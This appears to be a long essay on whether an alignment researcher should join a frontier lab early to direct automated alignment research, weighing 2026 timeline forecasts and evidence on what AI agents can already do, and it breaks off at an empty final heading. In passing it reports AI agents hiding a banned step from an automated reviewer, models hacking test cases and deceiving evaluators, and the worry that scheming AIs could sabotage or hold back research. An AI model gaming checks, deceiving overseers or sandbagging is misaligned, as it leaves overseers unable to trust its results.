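# How a career bet on directing automated alignment research inside an AI lab fares if timelines are long

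## What the bet is and how timelines can turn out long

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. *AI safety researcher career review*, a guide for people considering the field, describes the problem as designing powerful AI systems that do what we want without unintended consequences. The work includes finding training methods that make models more honest or less likely to cheat on tasks, testing models, and developing theories about how systems far more capable than today's would behave. Universities and non-profits do such research, but a good part of it happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

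AI systems have begun to do some alignment research. In an August 2026 experiment by Anthropic, AI agents working as researchers found a training method that beat the ideas of experienced people. Automated alignment research is research that AI systems mostly do themselves, while people direct and check it. Some alignment researchers plan their careers around its arrival. They want to be inside a frontier lab, in a position to direct AI systems, when those systems take over most of the research. To get there early, they put position and supervisory skill ahead of deep technical expertise. This position-first plan is a bet on dates, because the researcher gives up expertise that takes many years to build in order to be in the right place at a particular time, which may come much later than expected or not at all.

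A timeline is a forecast of when an AI milestone will arrive. A useful timeline gives probabilities for different years rather than a single date, for example a 25% chance by the end of 2028 and a 60% chance by the end of 2035 (invented figures). The most important milestone for this bet is full automation, when AI systems can do alignment research from start to finish without human researchers. Here, a long timeline means that full automation arrives after about 2035, or not within a working career.

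People in the field often talk about a milestone that comes before full automation and is easily confused with it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls it an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. It means AI that safely does all the intellectual tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. An alignment MVP might still need human supervisors, in principle even when it is well above human level. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the stage at which people no longer play a meaningful role in keeping the research safe or good. Full automation is close to hand-off. A forecast that AI will match the best alignment researchers in 2029 therefore doesn't imply that those researchers will have nothing to do in 2030.

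### The argument for going early

The case for the position-first plan runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems will soon do most alignment research.
2. Whoever is inside a frontier lab at that point will direct far more labour than one person can supply.
3. Nobody can buy that access late.
4. So the years a researcher spends on technical depth before then are wasted.

Different people have defended different lines of this, and no one named below should get the credit, or the blame, for all four.

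It is close to official policy at the labs that AI will do most of the research. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a report on AI takeover at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, discusses this in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan…* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin. The plan is roughly that once AI starts to automate AI research and development, the company moves a substantial share of that AI labour from speeding up development to protective work. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team OpenAI had built by 2023 around a version of this idea, with a four-year deadline. Leike, who co-led that team and now leads alignment work at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that alignment increasingly looks solvable.

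For this to come true soon, AI systems have to be capable of the research, people have to be able to tell whether the results are any good, and both have to happen within a few years. The second condition gets less attention than it should. Carlsmith worries that AI systems will cheat their way to good marks, or produce output that human judges don't know how to assess. He points out that human researchers already disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Leike's post has some evidence of cheating. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to hack its test cases, and OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations. These are old models, and Leike is optimistic despite them. But AI systems can clearly be capable of the research without producing output people can trust, and in that case automation may take a long time to finish. A long timeline makes "soon" false by definition, but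 whether AI still does *most* of the work depends on why the timeline turned out long.

How much good the bet could do depends on the claim about directing more labour. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025) that a short window in which AI works at roughly the human level might be enough to get "millions of person-years" of labour out of it. (He discloses a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, its president and a co-founder.) If a thousand people shared the job of directing one million person-years, each would steer 1,000. Even if 99% of that were redundant or useless, each would still get ten person-years of good research in a few months, far more than anyone could do by hand. People call this leverage, meaning how much good a given effort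 does in a given timeline, leaving aside how likely that timeline is.

But an individual gets that leverage only if the company points the labour at alignment. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith lists "pivoting to doing a ton of automated alignment research at the right time" among the good things a frontier lab is well placed to do. In the same footnote he says he is wary of impact stories in which Anthropic does such things at significant commercial cost. The company also has to be at the frontier when the time comes, and Karnofsky says he doesn't know whether Anthropic will be in a few years.

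The bet also requires the researcher to be one of the people doing the directing. In the LessWrong post *Under what conditions should humans stop pursuing technical…*, the author can't imagine many "research fleet manager" positions existing and thinks rookies probably shouldn't get them. That seems to me the most serious problem for a newcomer who joined early with little training, since years of seniority may not be what qualifies someone for these positions.

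The labour may not sit only inside the labs. Karnofsky thinks outside groups have advantages of their own and can matter as much. *Sequent* (2026) proposes a large new organisation outside the labs to automate theoretical alignment research, though it concedes that the necessary scale is hard for small non-profits to reach. A long timeline doesn't automatically break any of these conditions, but they have to hold for ten or fifteen years instead of the two or three that the short version of the bet needs.

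The claim that nobody can get access late is plausible, because trust and seniority accumulate slowly and a company in the most important months of its history will have little time to vet strangers. For the claim to hold, labs must stop admitting newcomers to real influence at about the time automation arrives, and early joiners must keep their influence until then. Recent hiring doesn't fit this very well. Karnofsky and Carlsmith both joined Anthropic in 2025 after years elsewhere, including nearly seven at Open Philanthropy for Carlsmith. But they are weak evidence, since they are unusual cases and joined before automation arrived. Still, a long timeline undermines this premise more clearly than any other, because it leaves a decade or more in which to apply.

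Getting hired takes technical skill in any case. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science*, a 2026 job posting with a salary range of $250,000 to $445,000 plus equity, calls for strong hands-on experience training, evaluating or debugging large models, and for people who don't need close daily supervision. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* calls for much the same experience. A researcher can therefore trade technical skill for position only above the level needed to be hired.

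The conclusion that years spent on depth are wasted follows only if depth pays off through research done by hand, and if AI overtakes that research before the payoff comes. The LessWrong post argues more carefully that short enough timelines devalue the *training* of new researchers, even if they don't entirely devalue research under way now. If a system that solves alignment arrives tomorrow, there isn't much point in running MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, this summer. The post also allows for a period of weeks to years in which people usefully work alongside AI. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, another forum post, goes further, arguing that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda has value because people can give it to later AI systems as a direction to pursue.

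Directing AI research also requires judging what the AI produces. If it takes an expert to spot a subtly bad result, then good supervision depends partly on deep expertise, which weakens the argument somewhat even on short timelines. On long timelines, the premise about AI overtaking the researcher fails, because a doctorate takes about five years and there is time to finish it and use it.

### Three assets and one choice

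An early career provides at least three things: a lab position, supervisory skill and technical depth. Some last longer than others, and the argument counts only the first. A lab position is a job at a frontier lab and the access, trust, seniority and influence that come with it. Supervisory skill is the ability to choose tasks for AI systems, divide them up and judge the results. Technical depth is expertise built over years of doing research by hand in one area. A person can have one without the others. A professor may have great depth but no access to a lab, and someone who runs AI agents all day at a small non-profit may have only supervisory skill.

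In late 2026 Marit, a hypothetical researcher, has two years' experience running experiments at a non-profit, an offer from a frontier lab and a place on a doctoral programme. On the position-first plan she joins the lab in early 2027, learns to run AI agents, works on whatever earns trust, and gives up her specialism. On the depth-first plan she spends the early years on a doctorate or its equivalent, in her case from autumn 2027 to around 2032, and seeks influence later. On the mixed plan she takes the lab job but reserves time, say a day a week, to build depth in one area and produce work that other employers can see.

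Some lab jobs leave room for the mixed plan. OpenAI's Alignment Science job posting lists externally publishable research among the duties. The Alignment Oversight posting describes projects of three to six months, which suit producing results better than pursuing a question that needs three years.

If full automation arrives in early 2029, position-first Marit has been inside a lab for two years and depth-first Marit is in the second year of her doctorate. If it arrives in early 2040, position-first Marit has been inside for thirteen years, and depth-first Marit has a doctorate and perhaps eight years there. In an interview that 80,000 Hours (2026) recorded in May, the career adviser Benjamin Todd says that a fresh graduate and a senior official have very different leverage, so people should weigh their career stage against the urgency of the risks. Marit is closer to the graduate and has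 a lot to gain from waiting if there is time.

### Three ways to get a long timeline

Progress might be slow throughout. Cotra describes people who expect the next 25 or 50 years to go much like the last 25 or 50, but she sees a pretty good chance that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the hunter-gatherer era. AI agents can already produce some useful alignment research, so slow progress would now have to mean that the gains flatten out soon and AI remains a good research tool. A lab position would then be a job at an influential company, without a large number of AI researchers to direct. Supervisory skill would matter less, and technical depth would still be valuable because people would do the hard research themselves.

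A stall is different. Here AI does much of the research for a long period but still needs skilled people to set direction and check results. The scenarios that David Demitri Africa has published for automating alignment research contain something like its beginning: in his moderate case people can hand over open-ended empirical work by mid-2027, but not a full research cycle. (In his aggressive case researchers are by then managing mostly or entirely AIs.)

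Carlsmith's essay gives reasons why the remaining part might take a long time. He expects empirical alignment research to be comparatively easy to evaluate because experiments can test its claims. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate, since the main test is people thinking about it. There may be too few examples and experts to train on, or nobody may do the tedious work of making AI good at alignment research. AI systems that secretly pursue their own ends might sabotage the research or hold back their best work. In the 80,000 Hours transcript, Cotra says that checking everything slows the work down, but not checking could give the AIs the power to take over.

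The lab position keeps much of its leverage while a stall lasts, and supervisory skill is used daily. Depth matters to the extent that good checking requires it. It is less clear how many people would be needed. Carlsmith imagines a version in which AI research continues without waiting for people, who step in only when they find a problem. That version might need few of them. Early on, a stall would look much like the last stretch before full automation, so Marit could be several years into one before she recognized it.

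The remaining route to long timelines is a deliberate slowdown by companies or governments. "AI 2040: Plan A", from Daniel Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project, proposes replacing the race with roughly a decade of slower, transparent development, partly to allow more time for solving alignment. Kokotajlo, who discusses the plan with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), offers it as a proposal and not as a prediction. Carlsmith supports global restraint on building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely. Karnofsky doubts that companies would slow down by themselves, since too many of the players don't want to. He thinks getting to a really low level of risk requires government policy.

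A slowdown holds back model capability, so supervisory skill probably goes out of date more slowly than it does now. Technical depth has more time to mature and is in greater demand, because the extra years are meant for learning to make AI safe. The effect on the value of a position inside a lab is harder to predict. A slowdown could push a lab to give alignment a larger share of its people and computing power, which would favour those already inside. Transparent development could equally let outsiders see much of what only employees see today, and regulators would need technical staff of their own.

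## How likely a long timeline is

Marit needs some idea of how probable a long timeline is before she signs anything. There are many published forecasts, but most of them give dates for some other event.

### Which event to forecast

Marit cares about when alignment research will be fully automated, but forecasters usually publish dates for three related milestones. Full automation of AI research and development (AI R&D) means that a lab no longer needs people to improve its AI systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across all or nearly all intellectual work, though forecasters define it differently. Transformative AI means AI that has a dramatic effect on the world, whatever its exact abilities. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) loosely defines it as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and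 is powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned.

Forecast dates for such events can be decades apart. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* reports an October 2023 survey, old by this field's standards, in which 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that full automation of every occupation would be technically possible by 2116. A machine that beats people at every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions.

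Automated research might not transform the world quickly, either. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) points out that a lab that replaced all its staff with AI might do research only twice as fast, because experiments would still have to wait for computing power, though he also allows for a speedup of ten or twenty times. If research only doubles in speed, transformative AI could still be a long way off when Marit's job disappears.

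Full automation of AI R&D is therefore her best substitute. Ryan Greenblatt gives a usable definition in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post about software engineering from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. He counts AI R&D as fully automated when firing all the people would slow it by only about 5%. He also forecasts a weaker milestone, "parity", a term he takes from Cotra. A company reaches parity when it would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. People may still be quite useful at that point.

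Alignment researchers train models and run experiments much as other AI researchers do, so forecasts of when AI R&D will be automated are a fairly good substitute for forecasts about alignment research. But conceptual alignment work is harder to check than whether a training run got faster, so it may take longer to automate. A forecast for AI R&D as a whole is therefore probably somewhat early for alignment research.

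### The main forecasts from 2026

The most recent forecast also has one of the shortest timelines. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better AI systems that speed it up further.

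The group's August update shows how it arrives at dates like this. It forecasts when there will be an "Automated Coder", meaning AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the simplest version of the method, the forecasters take the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers, subtract one, and assume the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses are that the factor is 2 today, that the remainder doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder arrives when the factor reaches 20. The remainder then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the milestone in spring 2028.

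Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound for today's factor. If he started there, the part above 1 would need to double almost nine times, and the date would slip to about spring 2030. So even a very pessimistic starting point doesn't produce a long timeline with this method. A long timeline would require the trend to slow or coding to turn out to be the easy part of research.

The AI Futures Project also extrapolates from AI companies' revenue and from the length of tasks AI can complete, and gets similar dates from all three methods. Its forecasters concede that they may have chosen parameters that suited their existing beliefs. One of them, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was too confident and lowered its figures to 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. That leaves a 20% chance that even the coding milestone arrives after January 2035. These forecasts assume that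 AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

Leaders of AI companies gave similarly short forecasts. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October that he expects AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). His test is whether a system that knows only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity for itself. He has also acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

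Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, forecast something closer to the event Marit cares about. In May he said there was a better than 60% chance that AI systems would be capable of fully autonomous research and development by the end of 2028, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026).

Forecasts from company leaders like Hassabis and Clark deserve some weight, even though their companies benefit from excitement about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked pretty well. Stretching Hassabis's range by the same factor of one to three gives about 2028 to 2035, but nobody knows whether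 a correction that worked for short forecasts also works for a milestone several years away.

The same comparison counts against the most sceptical group. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) in April and May. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether such predictions can be graded, reports that the institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms the top 10% of professionals on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The experts' median date for AGI is 2050.

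Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. That is a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but not to ignore them, since people can misjudge 18 months of test scores and still be right that the last part of the work is hard.

The forecasting site Metaculus pools its users' estimates of when AGI will arrive, and Ord describes the result as very broad. The average expected wait there fell from about 50 years to about five over five years. Researchers who publish on AI are also very divided. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 of them in early October. About 22% said that AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five, but 52% said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.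 The survey was small and online, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

Some forecasts are too vague to help here. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, with "AGI 2027". Lee points out that Benaich doesn't define AGI, so nobody can say what would make the prediction true or how it bears on a researcher's job.

In a review recorded in July, Wiblin finds fully automated AI R&D in 2028 plausible if current trends continue, but he still sees a very real chance that it takes until the mid-2030s. Nobody knows how many different skills an AI system needs before it can run the whole research process. Current models may lack something crucial, such as the ability to generalise to very unfamiliar problems. Training on tasks that a computer can mark automatically may make AI superb at coding but leave it mediocre at open-ended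 projects. He adds that by 2030 the AI industry will be using too large a share of the world's chips to keep scaling up computing power at today's pace. If AI hasn't automated the research by then, further progress may have to come with slower growth in computing power.

### What a median hides

Ord uses Kokotajlo's forecast to show why one date is a poor summary. The forecast is a probability distribution over when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As of March 2026, the most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that AI would reach this milestone by then. His median was 2030. He put 10% on arrival within about a year and another 10% on arrival after 2050.

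A distribution like this has a long right tail because the milestone can't arrive earlier than now but could be decades away. The probability is concentrated in the next few years and then declines slowly. The median has half of the probability on either side, so it would be the same whether the later half all fell in 2031 or stretched to 2100, though those are very different prospects for somebody choosing a career.

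Ord breaks Kokotajlo's distribution down by US presidential term. There is a 28% chance that the milestone arrives in the current term, which ends in January 2029, a 35% chance in the next term, 13% in the one after that, and 24% after January 2037. So even under the distribution of one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, there is a 37% chance that the milestone arrives after January 2033, when Marit would already have finished a doctorate ending around 2032. She would miss this if she treated the median of 2030 as a date and concluded that the doctorate was pointless.

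Long tails also make it risky to convert a forecast of one milestone into a forecast of another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automating coding has a 60% chance of taking 2 years and a 40% chance of taking 20. Suppose also that automating the rest of research then has a 60% chance of taking 1 more year and a 40% chance of taking 10, however long coding took. The median total is 12 years, not the 3 years you get by adding the two medians, because there is only a 36% chance that both steps go quickly.

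The same effect appears in Greenblatt's forecasts. His median dates for parity and for AI that dominates top experts are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects the gap to be only about 1.75 years if parity arrives before 2035. Adding 3.5 years to an early parity date would therefore give too late a date for AI that dominates top experts.

Ord's distribution for transformative AI is broader than Kokotajlo's. His median is 2038, and he puts 10% on arrival before about 2029 and 10% on arrival more than a century from now. He gives about a 1 in 5 chance that it comes within five years. He argues that the spread should be wide because well-informed people still disagree, and a narrow forecast requires near-certainty that most of them are wrong. That seems right, but it doesn't settle where the median should be, and Todd's comparison gives some reason to put it earlier.

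### Three periods and two sets of weights

Marit needs only rough probabilities for three periods, which she can take from Ord's figures. His distribution puts 20% of the probability before early 2031 (five years after his essay), 30% between then and 2038 (his median), and 50% after 2038.

The short-leaning weights come from Greenblatt's reply to Ord's essay. He gives "maybe" a 25% chance of full AI R&D automation in less than two and a half years and 50% in less than five. He adds that his view is a bit wider, with a later median, after taking other people's opinions into account. His reply has no figures beyond five years, so the weights assume that the remaining 50% divides in the same 3-to-5 ratio as Ord's 30% and 50%, which gives about 19% and 31%.

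| When the milestone arrives | Broad weights | Short-leaning weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before early 2031 | 20% | 50% |
| Early 2031 to 2038 | 30% | 19% |
| After 2038, or never | 50% | 31% |

The borrowed proportion matters quite a lot. Kokotajlo's distribution also puts about half its probability before 2031, but converting his presidential terms to these periods gives roughly 28% for the middle period and 22% after 2038. Someone who thinks AI will either automate research fairly soon or take only a little longer should use something like 50/28/22 instead. Anyone who takes the AI Futures Project's November title at face value would put well over 50% before 2031.

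A long timeline begins in 2035, which falls within the middle period. If that period's probability is spread evenly across its seven years, about two-sevenths of it comes after 2035. A long timeline then has a probability of nearly 60% with the broad weights and about 36% with the short-leaning ones. A plan that works only if automation comes early therefore has a large chance of failing with either set.

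Ord forecasts AI that transforms the world and Greenblatt forecasts the automation of AI R&D, so part of the gap between their dates comes from the definitions. For Marit's purposes, Ord's dates are probably somewhat late, because AI could automate alignment research well before it transforms the world. Greenblatt's are probably somewhat early, because alignment research may be automated later than the rest of AI R&D. It makes sense to compare plans under both sets of dates.

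The weights are also only probabilities, so they leave out leverage. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates leverage separately. Mixing the two often causes confusion. Ord notes that some people talk mostly about the next few years because those years would matter so much, while others talk about later years because they are more likely, and both can be right.

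A deliberate slowdown needs its own adjustment. Greenblatt says in his post that his forecasts mostly leave out aggressive policy to slow AI down, though he isn't sure he has been consistent about it. Suppose Marit thinks there is a 20% chance of a decade-long slowdown that pushes full automation past 2038. This figure is invented, and she would have to supply her own. She would multiply each short-leaning weight by 0.8 and add 20 points to the last period, which gives about 40/15/45. The chance of early automation falls from 50% to 40%, and arrival after 2038 becomes the most likely of the three periods.

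## What AI already does in alignment research, and what would be left to people in a stall

If automation stalls, Marit's job will be whatever AI can't do and whatever people won't trust it to do. Research from 2026 gives a fairly good idea of both, though much of the evidence comes from the companies that make the AI.

### Problems with a score

AI does best when there is already a way to score progress on a problem. The clearest example is Anthropic's August experiment, in which AI agents worked on ten well-known faults in language models (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The faults included deception (here, stating something the model knows to be false when under pressure), sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (obeying a disguised harmful request). All ten had benchmarks, standard tests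 that produce a score.

Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. It then used the method to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agent posted the result where the other four could read it. The cycle repeated for up to 48 hours.

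The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% on a test therefore closed half the gap to 100%. For each fault, the researchers combined three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on one test and none of it on another would score 0, rather than the 45% an ordinary average would give. This makes it hard to score well by improving on only one test.

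For all ten faults, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and Anthropic's team then compared the agents with 28 people who averaged 2.5 years of work on technical AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. The researchers spent up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30, covering seven of the ten faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the safety score and left the model's general abilities intact. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers earned $150.

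The people had one attempt each and couldn't improve their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best method was the highest scorer of roughly 150, which makes it look better than it is, because some methods score well by luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at frontier labs might have come up with stronger ideas.

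Another result is harder to discount. The 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. When the team added two agents to reject ideas that an AI judge found too ordinary, the winning methods scored higher for novelty than the human ideas did. The people in this study had about as much experience as Marit has now, so on problems like these her ideas might not add much.

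The people running the experiment still chose the faults and the benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks mattered because when the agents optimised only one, the improvement didn't carry over to new tests. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these they resubmitted the same method, hoping for a lucky score, but in a few they tried to hide a banned step from the automated reviewer. None of the cheating attempts produced a winning method, though Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

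In a test closer to a lab's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten faults in an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and reached 65% on an automated safety audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%. The result is impressive, but the audit covered only those ten faults, so the scores don't mean that the agent did nine-tenths of the work of aligning a commercial model.

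### Questions without a score

Agents did much worse when nobody gave them a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how a model that works on tables can detect data unlike its training data.

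An agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on AI usage, and access to chips and the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Of the eleven collaborators on the study who said what they had expected, nine had thought the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. But both reviewers confidently rejected the papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

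The agents lacked judgement. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the tables question, it tested a few possible warning signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of that kind would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

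The agents also got good criticism and didn't use it well. Each could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It found many of the flaws the human experts later found, but listed the fatal ones alongside trivial ones. The agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again.

Two papers is a tiny sample, and the reviewers, who had their own answers to the questions, knew that AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw almost all the same failures, so the problem probably wasn't specific to Claude. They plan to test newer models, which may do better. For now, the study is the best evidence that open-ended research still needed people in mid-2026.

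### What the labs report about their own work

The labs' figures cover far more work than these experiments do, but they are mostly self-reported. In September, OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

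OpenAI also reported that, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Each intervention could be anything from a small correction to a complete change of plan, so the figure doesn't measure how much people did. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

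By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of their own. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic rates its own research on a six-level scale developed by the research group Epoch AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5, where AI works without anyone in the loop. Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal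 records, so they measure how people worked with Claude, not the quality of the research.

Little of this effort goes to alignment. In one week in July, safety received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of the portion used for research that AI carried out. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that both figures are conservative, because the company counted a project as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally.

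The most independent figures come from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff. In November it reported that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the current speedup to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and found that researchers used AI mainly as an assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

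The estimate of 1.9 is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping other developers go faster. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he cited METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

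Anthropic's employees gave a much higher estimate in informal polls, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people answered without much thought. METR (2026) had similarly criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May, citing its sample size and the framing of its questions.

Even if the employees were right about their own tasks, the company wouldn't move 12 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. If a five-day project included one day of checking and AI did the other four days' work instantly, the project would be only five times faster, and the researcher would spend all her time checking. Something like this has already happened at Anthropic, where The Decoder reports that human code review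 has become the bottleneck.

### Whether the speedup feeds itself

A stall becomes less likely if better AI produces still better AI without extra help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this as a set of feedback loops. Each step in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities.

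Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% better AI produces 5% more research (an elasticity of 0.5) and 10% more research produces 8% better AI (an elasticity of 0.8). The product of the elasticities is 0.4, so a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 4%, then 1.6%, and the total levels off at about 17%. If the product were above 1, each improvement would lead to a bigger one.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the loops aren't yet strong enough for that, though they seem to be getting stronger. The paper also allows that AI could get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at broader, economically valuable tasks. The agents did well on scored problems and badly on open questions, which fits that possibility.

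Even if the loop can't sustain itself, progress needn't stall, because labs can keep adding chips and staff. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, although it wasn't confident, and Anthropic considers a stall unlikely. The rest of this section assumes that automation stays at its late-2026 level for ten years to see what the job would involve, not as a forecast.

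### Which work people can check

Carlsmith's distinction between empirical and conceptual alignment research helps predict which work would stay with people. He compares empirical research to ordinary science. A biologist has to judge whether an experiment was worth doing and what its result means, but more experiments can show that she was wrong. Work that aims to raise or lower a clear number, such as how often a model gives in to a mistaken user, is even easier to check.

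Conceptual alignment research includes working out how AI might go wrong in ways nobody has seen, criticising methods that nobody can test yet, and writing safety cases, which are arguments that a particular system is safe enough. Carlsmith compares this to philosophy and political debate, where disagreements can last a very long time.

In the August experiment on the ten faults, agents did almost all of the work, which was measured by a clear number. The NeurIPS questions were empirical research, and agents did the engineering but not the judging. The reviewers easily saw that the agents' papers were bad, which fits his view that people can evaluate empirical work fairly well. The agents' ability limited automation there, and that is the easier kind of obstacle to remove because a lab that can recognise good work can train AI to produce more of it.

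Even if AI became good at conceptual research, people would struggle to confirm this, so a better model wouldn't be enough to justify handing the work over. In a stall, people would probably keep conceptual research for longest. They would also keep the larger judgements in empirical research, such as which question to ask, what would count as an answer and when to give up on an approach.

People may lose the smaller judgements to AI. Anthropic tested whether AI could choose a better next step than the person had chosen in real research sessions. The best model's choice beat the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to a summary by gentic.news. Picking the next step is much easier than picking the problem, but such choices make up a lot of a researcher's day.

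There are also reasons to doubt that conceptual work will stay with people. Carlsmith thinks the best AI systems are already decent at philosophy, and conceptual work doesn't have to wait for slow experiments. He also thinks people have a weak record of judging such work. A lab in a hurry could therefore let AI write its safety cases without establishing that AI was good at it, because nobody could show that they were worse than the human ones.

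### A working week in 2033

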